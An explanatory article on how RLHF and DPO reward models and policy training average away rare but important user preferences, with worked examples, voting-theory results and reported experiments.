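# Learning rare but important user preferences from human feedback

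## What is a rare but important preference, and how does training normally learn preferences?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. The developer uses many thousands of these judgments to fit a scoring model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is still in use, as Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. One scoring model usually has to represent everyone's preferences, so a preference that few people express can have almost no effect on it, even when a great deal depends on that preference.

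*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students through college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose advice they relied on to work out how to pay for college.

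Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of the customers are high-income. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each high-income customer gains 1 unit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and each of the other 20% loses 10. The average effect of leaving it out is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so customers are worse off on average even though 80% of them prefer the change.

Each of those votes is a comparison, which is one person's judgment that one of two responses to a prompt is better. That person, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user, is called a rater. A comparison records which response the rater chose but not the intensity of the preference, meaning how much the rater gains or loses by getting one response instead of the other. It also omits the customer's income, even though the vote depends on it. The scoring model, or reward model, receives only prompts and responses.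 Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but never reaches the reward model.

### Rare, and important

A rare preference is one that appears in few comparisons, sometimes because few users hold it. For example, someone who uses a screen reader, software that reads text aloud, may need answers without wide tables, diagrams drawn in punctuation or strings of emoji. She needs this on nearly every prompt she sends, but hardly anyone else asks for it.

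In other cases almost everyone holds the preference but it only matters on an unusual request. Most people who ask whether two medicines are safe together would want a dangerous interaction named in the first line and not in the fifth paragraph. Such questions make up a sliver of what an assistant receives. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (2025) writes this kind of rarity as a mixture of common and rare situations:

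$$p(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{head}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{tail}}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, "head" means the common situations, "tail" means the rare ones, and $\alpha$ is the share of situations that are common. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, only one comparison in a hundred provides any information about the tail, no matter how many people agree on what should happen there.

An early practical example of rarity by prompt comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters checked each output for a list of faults, including harmful advice and encouraging, or failing to discourage, self-harm. Most of the listed faults were too rare for the team to find statistically significant differences between its models. InstructGPT also sometimes answered questions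 with false premises as if the premises were true, and the team suspected that the training set contained too few such questions.

The training data was over 96% English, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Yet it could follow those instructions, and answer questions about code, even though such examples were a tiny minority of the data. So a model can sometimes learn a preference from few examples. It can apply a general habit to cases where nobody supervised it, but problems arise when a rare case calls for different behavior.

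Preferences can also be important in two ways. Some are intense, meaning that the person who holds them gains or loses a lot, as the poorer student does with the Pell Grant. Others matter by an outside standard, such as safety or equal access, regardless of what the person feels. For example, a user with an eating disorder who asks for a crash diet may well rate an answer that provides one above a more careful answer, even though the careful answer is better for her health.

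A preference can also be strong without being important. Someone may detest the Oxford comma even though no standard of safety or access is at stake. For a related reason, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Strong feeling is evidence that something matters, but a developer still has to find out what it is.

### Rare does not mean mistaken

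Some outlying votes are noise, but not all. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, shows a pair of ChatGPT answers so close in content that any choice between them would be mostly noise. InstructGPT's raters, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their disagreements must include a fair number of near-ties and lapses of attention.

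But it also contains people who want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) draws on an older finding from crowdsourcing research, that "one truth" in crowdsourced answers is a myth, and warns that a single reward can subdue the opinions of minority groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, describe a line of research that treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn. The low-income student who votes for the Pell Grant answer accurately reports what helps her, so a method that smooths her vote away as noise discards correct information.

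A rare preference also need not conflict with what other people want. If the screen-reader user gets plain paragraphs, the person who likes tables can still get tables. They conflict only if both must receive the same response. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model is asked whether a city should expand car-free streets and is told explicitly that access for people with limited mobility comes first. It succeeds if it follows that priority coherently, and nobody else's answer changes. The Pell Grant case lies in between, because if the chatbot cannot tell who is asking, richer students must also take a moment to read a line about financial aid. A hard conflict arises when one answer has to be everyone's default and people want opposite things from it, which is a narrower class of cases than the word "minority" suggests.

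### The standard pipeline

RLHF begins with a language model already trained on a large body of text. The developer first trains it further on example answers written by people, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is called the reference model, and later training should not move too far from it.

The next step is to collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The reward model used about 33,000 prompts, which came from customers using OpenAI's test interface, with some written by the contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues capped the prompts at 200 per customer, which kept a few heavy users from filling the dataset. They told contractors to skip prompts that had a very unclear purpose or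 needed expertise the contractor lacked. To save money, they had only one person judge most comparisons.

The details have changed since 2022. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, while many applications also collect votes from users during everyday use. Model-written judgments supplement the human ones, in proportions that the leading developers do not publish. Many interfaces let a rater mark one answer as *much* better, which roughly indicates how strong the preference is, but training rarely uses this information. Lambert notes that even in early work with an eight-point scale, developers reduced the rating to a win or loss before they trained the reward model.

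To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. A recent textbook treatment, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, states it as follows, for a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "beats", $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$ of the two responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The developer then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice this means minimising the loss

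$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose, $y_l$ the one she passed over, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all comparisons in the dataset.

In the admissions chatbot example, if everyone votes for the answer they prefer, 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out. The training loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the score gap equals 0.8, so leaving the grant out scores higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The poorer students' votes narrow this gap, which would otherwise grow without limit. But if the omission lost them 1,000 units instead of 10, the fitted gap would still be 1.39, because their votes would be the same.

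The scores also can't show whether a question about an overdose has more at stake than one about spelling. Chen and colleagues point out that the data fixes the scores only up to a shift for each prompt, so adding 50 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the loss. The gap between two responses to the same prompt is meaningful, but it measures how reliably raters prefer one to the other. If 99 raters in 100 agree, the gap is about 4.6 for both the overdose question and the spelling question.

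With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant itself. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards high-scoring responses. The second is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used this penalty to keep the policy from drifting too far from the original model. One reason to limit drift is that a reward model is only reliable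 on text similar to what its raters saw.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's score, then divides by $Z(x)$, the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response, so developers have used reinforcement learning to approximate the ideal policy.

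Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round this. They solved the equation for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only the difference between two scores matters there, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

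$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when DPO appeared in May 2023, and that models built with it prompted a wave of research that autumn.

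The shortcut does little to help rare preferences, even though each DPO step gives more weight to comparisons that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. In the admissions example, once the gap has settled at $\ln 4$, each poorer student's comparison carries four times the weight of a richer student's, but there are only a quarter as many of them. The two effects cancel, so the policy continues to favor the majority's preference.

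### Who said it

In all these formulas, a training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. It doesn't identify the rater, though developers often have that information. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, to check whether their reward models would suit new people. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen raters, compared with 72.4% on those who had supplied the training data. The test required knowing who had rated what, but the reward model's input was only the prompt and the response. The small drop suggests that the reward models would also suit other contractors hired in the same way, but it is weak evidence about people whom that kind of hiring misses.

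*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes RLHF as working as if there were a single representative user. Some newer methods keep track of the rater. For example, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) infers a user's preferences from a small number of her comparisons.

### Where a rare preference can drop out

A rare preference can first be lost when the data is collected. It cannot enter the data if the people who hold it never rate answers, or if the prompts that would reveal it never come up. It can also be lost when raters judge on behalf of users. InstructGPT's raters judged answers to prompts that other people had written, without seeing where the answers would appear, and a sighted contractor has no reason to mark down a neat table that is hard to follow with a screen reader. Lambert lists formatting habits and verbosity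 among the biases that pass from such data into models.

Even when the poorer students do vote, training pools their comparisons with everyone else's, without identifying who made each one, and fits a single ranking to them all. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this ranking matches the one given by a voting rule called the Borda count.

Estimation error is a separate problem, because it can occur even when everyone agrees. If the training data contains only six questions about drug interactions, the reward model may score a seventh badly. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* argues that the parts of a reward model that respond to rare situations receive too little training signal, which leaves them overconfident and inconsistent, and that a policy can then exploit their errors.

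The last step is policy training. Even if the reward model accurately captures an 80 to 20 split in preferences, the policy may still give the majority's answer nearly every time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trace this kind of bias to the KL penalty itself and call the extreme case preference collapse.

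## Why does a single reward model lose what few people want?

A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons averages their preferences, weighting each group by its share of the data. A small group therefore changes the scores very little, however consistently its members choose.

Take two responses to one prompt, and suppose the raters fall into groups. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a rater from group $u$ prefers the first response, and let $\eta_u$ be the share of comparisons that come from that group. In the pooled data, the first response wins with probability

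$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

The training loss is lowest when the scores give this probability, $\sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \bar p$, as with the 80 to 20 split in the admissions example. The best-fitting scores therefore match the average, whatever mix of groups produced it. *MaxMin-RLHF* derives the same result for any number of groups.

With two groups, A and B, let A supply a share $\eta$ of the comparisons. Subtracting A's own probability from the pooled one gives

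$$\bar p - p_A = \eta\, p_A + (1-\eta)\, p_B - p_A = (1-\eta)(p_B - p_A)$$

So the pooled probability differs from group A's by the gap between the two groups' probabilities, multiplied by the share of the data that A did not supply. Suppose screen-reader users supply 5% of comparisons and choose plain paragraphs over a table 95% of the time, while everyone else chooses plain paragraphs 30% of the time. The pooled probability is then 33%, which is about 62 percentage points too low for screen-reader users and 3 points too high for everyone else.

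A reward model weights each group by its share of the comparisons, which can differ a lot from its share of users. A group that makes up 10% of users but provides only 2% of the comparisons gets a weight of 2%. The model also averages over raters who judged similar but not identical pairs, because a neural network gives similar inputs similar scores.

### Votes without stakes

Suppose a developer is thinking of replacing answer A with answer B. Of a hundred users, ninety would lose 1 unit each and ten would gain 20 each. The average effect is (−90 + 200)/100, a gain of 1.1 units per user. If all hundred vote for the answer that suits them, B wins 10% of the comparisons, and the fitted score difference is

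$$r(B) - r(A) = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.2$$

Training on these scores pushes the assistant away from B, although B is better on average. If the ten users gained only 5 units each, the votes would be the same, but B's average effect would be −0.4. The developer should then keep A, at least if average benefit is the goal.

A better training method can't fix this, because the comparisons don't record how strongly users prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any procedure that turns comparisons into scores, there is some population whose average preferences it ranks wrongly, even with unlimited data. If users instead reported the size of their gains and losses as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average.

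However, real raters sometimes pick the response they like less, and they do so more often when little is at stake, so their votes carry some information about the stakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person who would lose 1 unit from B still picks B about 27% of the time, while a person who would gain 20 picks it almost always. If all hundred users vote like this, B wins about 34% of comparisons and the fitted difference shrinks from −2.2 to −0.654. But if the ten users' gain falls from 20 units to 5, the difference only moves to −0.657, because the logistic curve is almost flat for gains this large and the votes barely change.

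The signal would be much better if everyone were less decisive. If all the stakes were divided by 20, so that ninety people lost 0.05 and ten gained 1, most votes would be close to coin flips, but B would win 51% of them and the reward model would correctly score B higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, shows that pooled win rates reliably identify the response with the highest average value only if each person's chance of choosing a response rises in a straight line with how much better it is for her. The logistic curve is nearly straight around 50% but flattens on both sides, so raters who answer firmly and consistently, as a developer would normally want, reveal less about how much is at stake for them.

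### Three or more responses

A reward model can match the pooled win rate exactly when there are two responses, but often can't when there are three. Suppose the college admissions chatbot could leave out the Pell Grant, mention it in one line, or give it a full section. The richer 80% of students prefer these in that order, and the poorer 20% in the reverse order, so every pair splits 80 to 20. But if the model's scores give the omission 80% against the single line, and the single line 80% against the full section, they must give the omission 94% against the full section, not 80%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that when people each follow the Bradley-Terry model, their pooled preferences do not, in general, follow it.

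So the fit has to compromise, and the compromise follows a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The Borda count of a response is its average probability of winning against the candidates for the same prompt:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates and a response counts as tying with itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs that the developer draws uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score at all.

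The proof is short in the version that Halpern and colleagues give. At the best fit, a small change in the score of $y$ no longer improves the loss, which requires

$$\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for $y$ against the other candidates, and the right side is the number it actually won. The predicted wins rise with $r(y)$, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back through Bradley and Terry to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

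Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a three-response example in which this order differs from the order by average benefit:

| Response | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of users, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of users, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a has by far the highest average, and it beats both b and c by 60 to 40. But b beats c by 90 to 10, and that large margin raises b's count above a's. The reward model therefore ranks b first, even though most users prefer a and gain a great deal from it. "The majority wins" is an accurate summary of RLHF only when there are two responses.

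In one fairly broad case, none of this does any harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's valuations vary around the average with the same distribution for every response, and independently across responses. Ordinary carelessness may produce this kind of variation. Valuations of the Pell Grant answer don't vary this way, because most students lose a little from it and a few gain a lot.

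### How a compromise can win

The same paper also rewrites a response's Borda count as the average, over people, of the fraction of candidates that the response beats in each person's ranking. The more candidates a person ranks above the response, the more she lowers its count, but how strongly she feels has no effect beyond that. A student who would lose her place at college without the grant and a student who finds the grant mildly interesting contribute the same amount if they rank the candidates in the same order.

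Scoring each answer by its average win rate against the others sometimes protects a minority's preference. Suppose the candidates are an answer that omits the grant, an answer that mentions it in one line, and four rambling answers that also mention it. The richer 80% of users rank the omission first, the one-line answer second and the rambling ones last. The poorer 20% rank the one-line answer first, then the rambling ones, and the omission last. The omission beats each of the other five answers 80 to 20, so its average is 0.80. The one-line answer loses to the omission 80 to 20 but beats the four rambling answers unanimously, so its average is (0.2 + 4)/5 = 0.84. The one-line answer therefore scores highest, and the chatbot learns to mention the grant.

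If the developer removes the four rambling answers, the omission wins 80 to 20, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The richer students could also make the omission win by voting insincerely for the rambling answers over the one-line answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

Halpern and colleagues describe how the Borda count tends to favour responses that are broadly acceptable over responses that some people love and others dislike. This works for a minority whose need can be met with one extra line, but not for people who need something distinctive. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium length. The pooled ranking puts medium first, though long and short summaries each have a higher average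 value.

### The candidates affect the result

In practice, a language model writes the candidates, and it writes some kinds of answer far more often than others, so they aren't drawn uniformly. Halpern and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the Borda count weights each rival by how often it appears in the comparisons. The ranking therefore depends on how the developer samples candidates, which has nothing to do with what people want.

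A small change in how often one response appears can reverse the ranking of two others. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups compare three responses, the first two of which appear equally often. Raising the third response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two. This effect persists even with infinitely many comparisons.

They also looked for the effect in real opinions, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each option. For 306 of the questions, about 20%, changing how often each option appears could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the winner. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car as their next vehicle. With uniform sampling,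 the Borda winner was the second most negative of the four options, which was no group's first choice, while the most negative option had the highest average value. Survey answers only stand in for chatbot responses, and the valuations come from a fitted model, but the groups did disagree.

Near-duplicate answers cause a related problem. A language model may phrase one popular answer in twenty slightly different ways, and each version counts as a separate alternative. According to Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard training is sensitive to such copies and designed a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. This stops the number of paraphrases from deciding the outcome, but it doesn't change how many votes each group has, and a developer still has to define when two answers count as close.

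Some developers further disadvantage minorities before training starts by recording only the majority's choice when several raters judge the same pair. Halpern and colleagues find this practice in many prominent systems. It makes an 80 to 20 split look the same as a 51 to 49 split. The fitted ranking then follows a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many rivals each defeats by majority. In the example with six answers about the Pell Grant, the omission defeats all five rivals and the one-line compromise defeats four, so the omission ranks first. With individual votes, the poorer students at least narrowed the gap between scores, but majority labels discard their votes whenever they are outnumbered.

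### When everyone agrees

The Borda theorem also assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. A real reward model computes every score from one shared set of parameters, so it can't raise one score without affecting others. As a result, it can fail to learn even a preference that every rater holds.

Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about medicines. The first is 100 words long, the second adds a 10-word sentence warning of a dangerous interaction, and the third rambles for 200 words. Every rater ranks the answer with the warning first and the rambling one last. In two of the three comparisons the preferred answer is much shorter, and in the other it is slightly longer, so a very crude reward model that scores answers only by length fits the rankings best by penalising length. It therefore scores the 100-word answer above the one with the warning, even though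 every rater preferred the warning.

Actual reward models use far more than length, but extra features don't fully remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues about reward models that add up any fixed number of features with fitted weights. For a wide class of training losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss, such a model can reverse a preference that all raters share, even with complete data. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer models. These proofs show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does. Such failures are a worry for preferences that matter only on unusual prompts, since thousands of comparisons about ordinary requests may shape the same parameters that score a drug warning.

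### How far off must the pooled model be?

*MaxMin-RLHF* turns the averaging argument into two lower bounds, meaning amounts by which a single reward model must fall short for some group. The analysis uses a reward model of the form $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y) \rangle$, where $\psi$ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response, and $\phi$ is the list of weights on them. Let $\phi^*$ be the weights that fit the pooled data and $\phi_u^*$ the weights that fit group $u$ alone. Then

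$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is again the group's share of the data, and $D$ is an upper limit on the size of the feature list. The symbol $\epsilon$ measures how distinct group $u$ is. It equals the distance from $u$ to some reference group, minus the largest distance from any other group to that reference group. The bound applies when $\epsilon$ is positive. Distance means total variation distance, which for a choice between two responses is the difference between the two groups' probabilities of choosing the first.

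With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, and the numerator becomes $(1-\eta)$ times that distance, which is the gap from the start of this section. Dividing by $4D$ converts a gap in probabilities into a gap in weights, because weights that are close together imply probabilities that are also close.

The other bound concerns the finished assistant. Write $F_u(\pi)$ for the average score that policy $\pi$ earns under group $u$'s own reward function, minus the KL penalty. The alignment gap is $F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$, where $\pi_u^*$ is the best policy for group $u$ alone and $\pi_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the best policy for the pooled reward. The published bound is

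$$\text{gap}_u \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\eta_u)\,\epsilon\,\lambda_\psi}{64\,L_\pi\,(\beta D)^2}$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, and $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. This eigenvalue is zero if some combination of features is zero for every response. $L_\pi$ equals $1/c$, where the policy gives every response a probability of at least $c$.

The printed formula is stronger than its proof supports. The last step inserts the first bound into a squared distance, so $\epsilon$ and $(1-\eta_u)$ should both be squared. Since neither exceeds 1, squaring can only lower the bound. With preferences at the maximum distance of 1, the factor drops from 0.8 to 0.64 for a group with a 20% share and from 0.2 to 0.04 for the other 80%, so the smaller group still fares worse.

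Either way, the bound gives no useful estimate of the damage to a real assistant. A language model spreads its probability over a huge number of possible responses, so $c$ is tiny and $L_\pi$ is enormous. The guaranteed gap is therefore close to zero, though the actual gap may be far larger.

### Is it impossible?

*MaxMin-RLHF* calls the bound on the alignment gap an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. However, the gap is measured against each group's own best policy, so some of it comes from having groups share one assistant. If one group wants long answers to a prompt and another wants short ones, no single policy can be the best for both. This is true whether the policy is trained with one reward model or ten. It is also true of the max-min objective that the paper proposes, which trains the policy to help whichever group it currently serves worst.

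Pooling puts more of the shortfall on the smaller group. In the two-group formula, the pooled probability differs from a group's own by 0.8 times the distance between the groups if that group supplies 20% of the data, and by 0.2 times if it supplies 80%. A developer could choose to divide the shortfall differently, but standard RLHF divides it this way by default.

Pooling can also cause losses that are avoidable even when everyone shares one assistant. For example, in a small experiment, *MaxMin-RLHF* trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write film reviews. In 80% of the comparisons, a sentiment classifier chose the more positive text, and in the other 20%, a rule chose the shorter text. These preferences are compatible, since a review can be both positive and short. Yet after RLHF with one reward model, the reviews were highly positive but longer than the minority wanted. Training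 with the max-min objective produced reviews that were both positive and short, which shows that one policy could suit both groups.

Averaging doesn't fully explain that failure. If the majority is indifferent to length, the shorter of two equally positive reviews should win 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60% of pooled comparisons. The pooled reward should therefore still favor short reviews, though much less than positive ones, for which the same calculation gives 90%. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a link between length and sentiment in the text, or the policy training itself.

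### What reward models get wrong in practice

*MaxMin-RLHF* also measured the loss directly in the reward model. The researchers simulated two groups of users by giving GPT-4 different instructions. One group preferred answers that a child in elementary school could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups in the training data, including an even 1:1 split, fitted one reward model for each ratio, and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

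| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Mean of the two | Mean weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Accuracy for the minority falls from 0.704 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Most of that fall happens between 1:1 and 2:1, when the minority still supplies at least a third of the data. The averaging formula predicts a pattern like this. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and where the groups disagree equally strongly, the larger group's choice scores higher as soon as that group passes half. Further growth in the majority mainly widens the gap between scores.

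The figures probably understate the problem on pairs where the two groups disagree. If the groups had disagreed about every pair, their accuracies would add up to about 1, but at 10:1 they add up to 1.136. The groups must therefore agree on some pairs, presumably because one answer was better, and a reward model can get those right for both.

The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the accuracy a developer would measure on test data with the same mix of groups as the training data. It is 0.686 with equal groups and 0.689 at 10:1. A routine check would therefore show no decline, even though the reward model went from predicting the minority's choices well to getting most of them wrong.

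The 2024 experiment used a language model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 stood in for people. Its two instructions were almost completely opposed, while real groups usually overlap more. A larger reward model might predict both groups better on the pairs where they agree, but it would still average their preferences because it would have no more information about who was voting.

A later test by Shirali and colleagues found a milder effect by a different measure. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on comparisons from three equally common types of simulated user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model that pooled everyone's labels agreed with the average of the three types' rewards on 89.6% of test pairs. Using only labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. Pooling therefore lowered agreement with the average user by about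 four percentage points, but the population had no minority, so the test doesn't show how a group with a tenth of the data would have fared.

Whether a single reward model can keep two conflicting standards apart depends largely on how clearly the prompt indicates which one applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness comparisons came with prompts that people had written to provoke bad behavior. As a result, the models learned which standard to apply to which prompts, although the researchers had expected them to blur the two.

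To hide which standard each label followed, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on the mixture, even though half of the mixture's labels were about avoiding harm. They later trained reward models that output a range of scores, which can flag conflicts between the standards.

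A single reward model can therefore learn a preference that applies to a recognisable kind of prompt, such as wanting a clear warning about drug interactions, if the training data contains enough examples. It can't learn the screen-reader user's preference this way, because she asks the same questions as everybody else.

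## What does policy training do to a minority view that the reward model has kept?

Even if a reward model records a minority's support exactly, policy training can nearly remove that minority's preferred answer from the assistant's output. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer to a prompt, 30% prefer another, and the reward model's scores reproduce this split. With a common setting for the KL penalty, a fully trained policy gives the second answer about once in 4,800 responses.

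### From votes to output

This follows from the earlier formula for the ideal policy. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant $Z(x)$ cancels from their ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

If $y_1$ wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, the best-fitting score gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting this gives

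$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write the same result as $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(y)^{1/\beta}$, where $p(y)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. The result applies to both RLHF and DPO.

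They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds among raters to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows the resulting odds in favour of the majority's answer when the reference model is equally likely to write either answer.

| Split among raters | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 70 to 30 | 2.3 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 6 × 10³⁶ to 1 |
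| 80 to 20 | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | 2 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

At the lowest setting, the policy gives the first answer 98% of the time even when the split is only 51 to 49, which could easily be noise.

Removing the KL penalty would make this worse, although Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the penalty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, includes a theorem that with no penalty, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring response. The penalty is the only part of the objective that keeps the minority's answer in the output, and at the usual weights the policy rarely gives that answer. Raising $\beta$ to 1 would restore the 70 to 30 split in this example, but it would also hold the policy closer to the reference model on every other prompt, so the policy would learn less from its raters in general.

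The formula describes the best policy under the objective, but a developer may stop training before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training target is still distorted.

### The reference model's own leanings

Even at $\beta = 1$, the policy's output matches the raters' votes only if the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. If the reference model and the raters are both split 90 to 10 towards the same answer, the policy's odds for that answer are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, and the other answer's share falls from 10% to about 1.2%. If the reference model is split 10 to 90 instead, the two effects cancel and each answer appears half the time. To reproduce the raters' 90 to 10 split, a developer would need $\beta = 0.5$ in the second case and an infinitely large $\beta$ in the first, so no single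 value works for every prompt.

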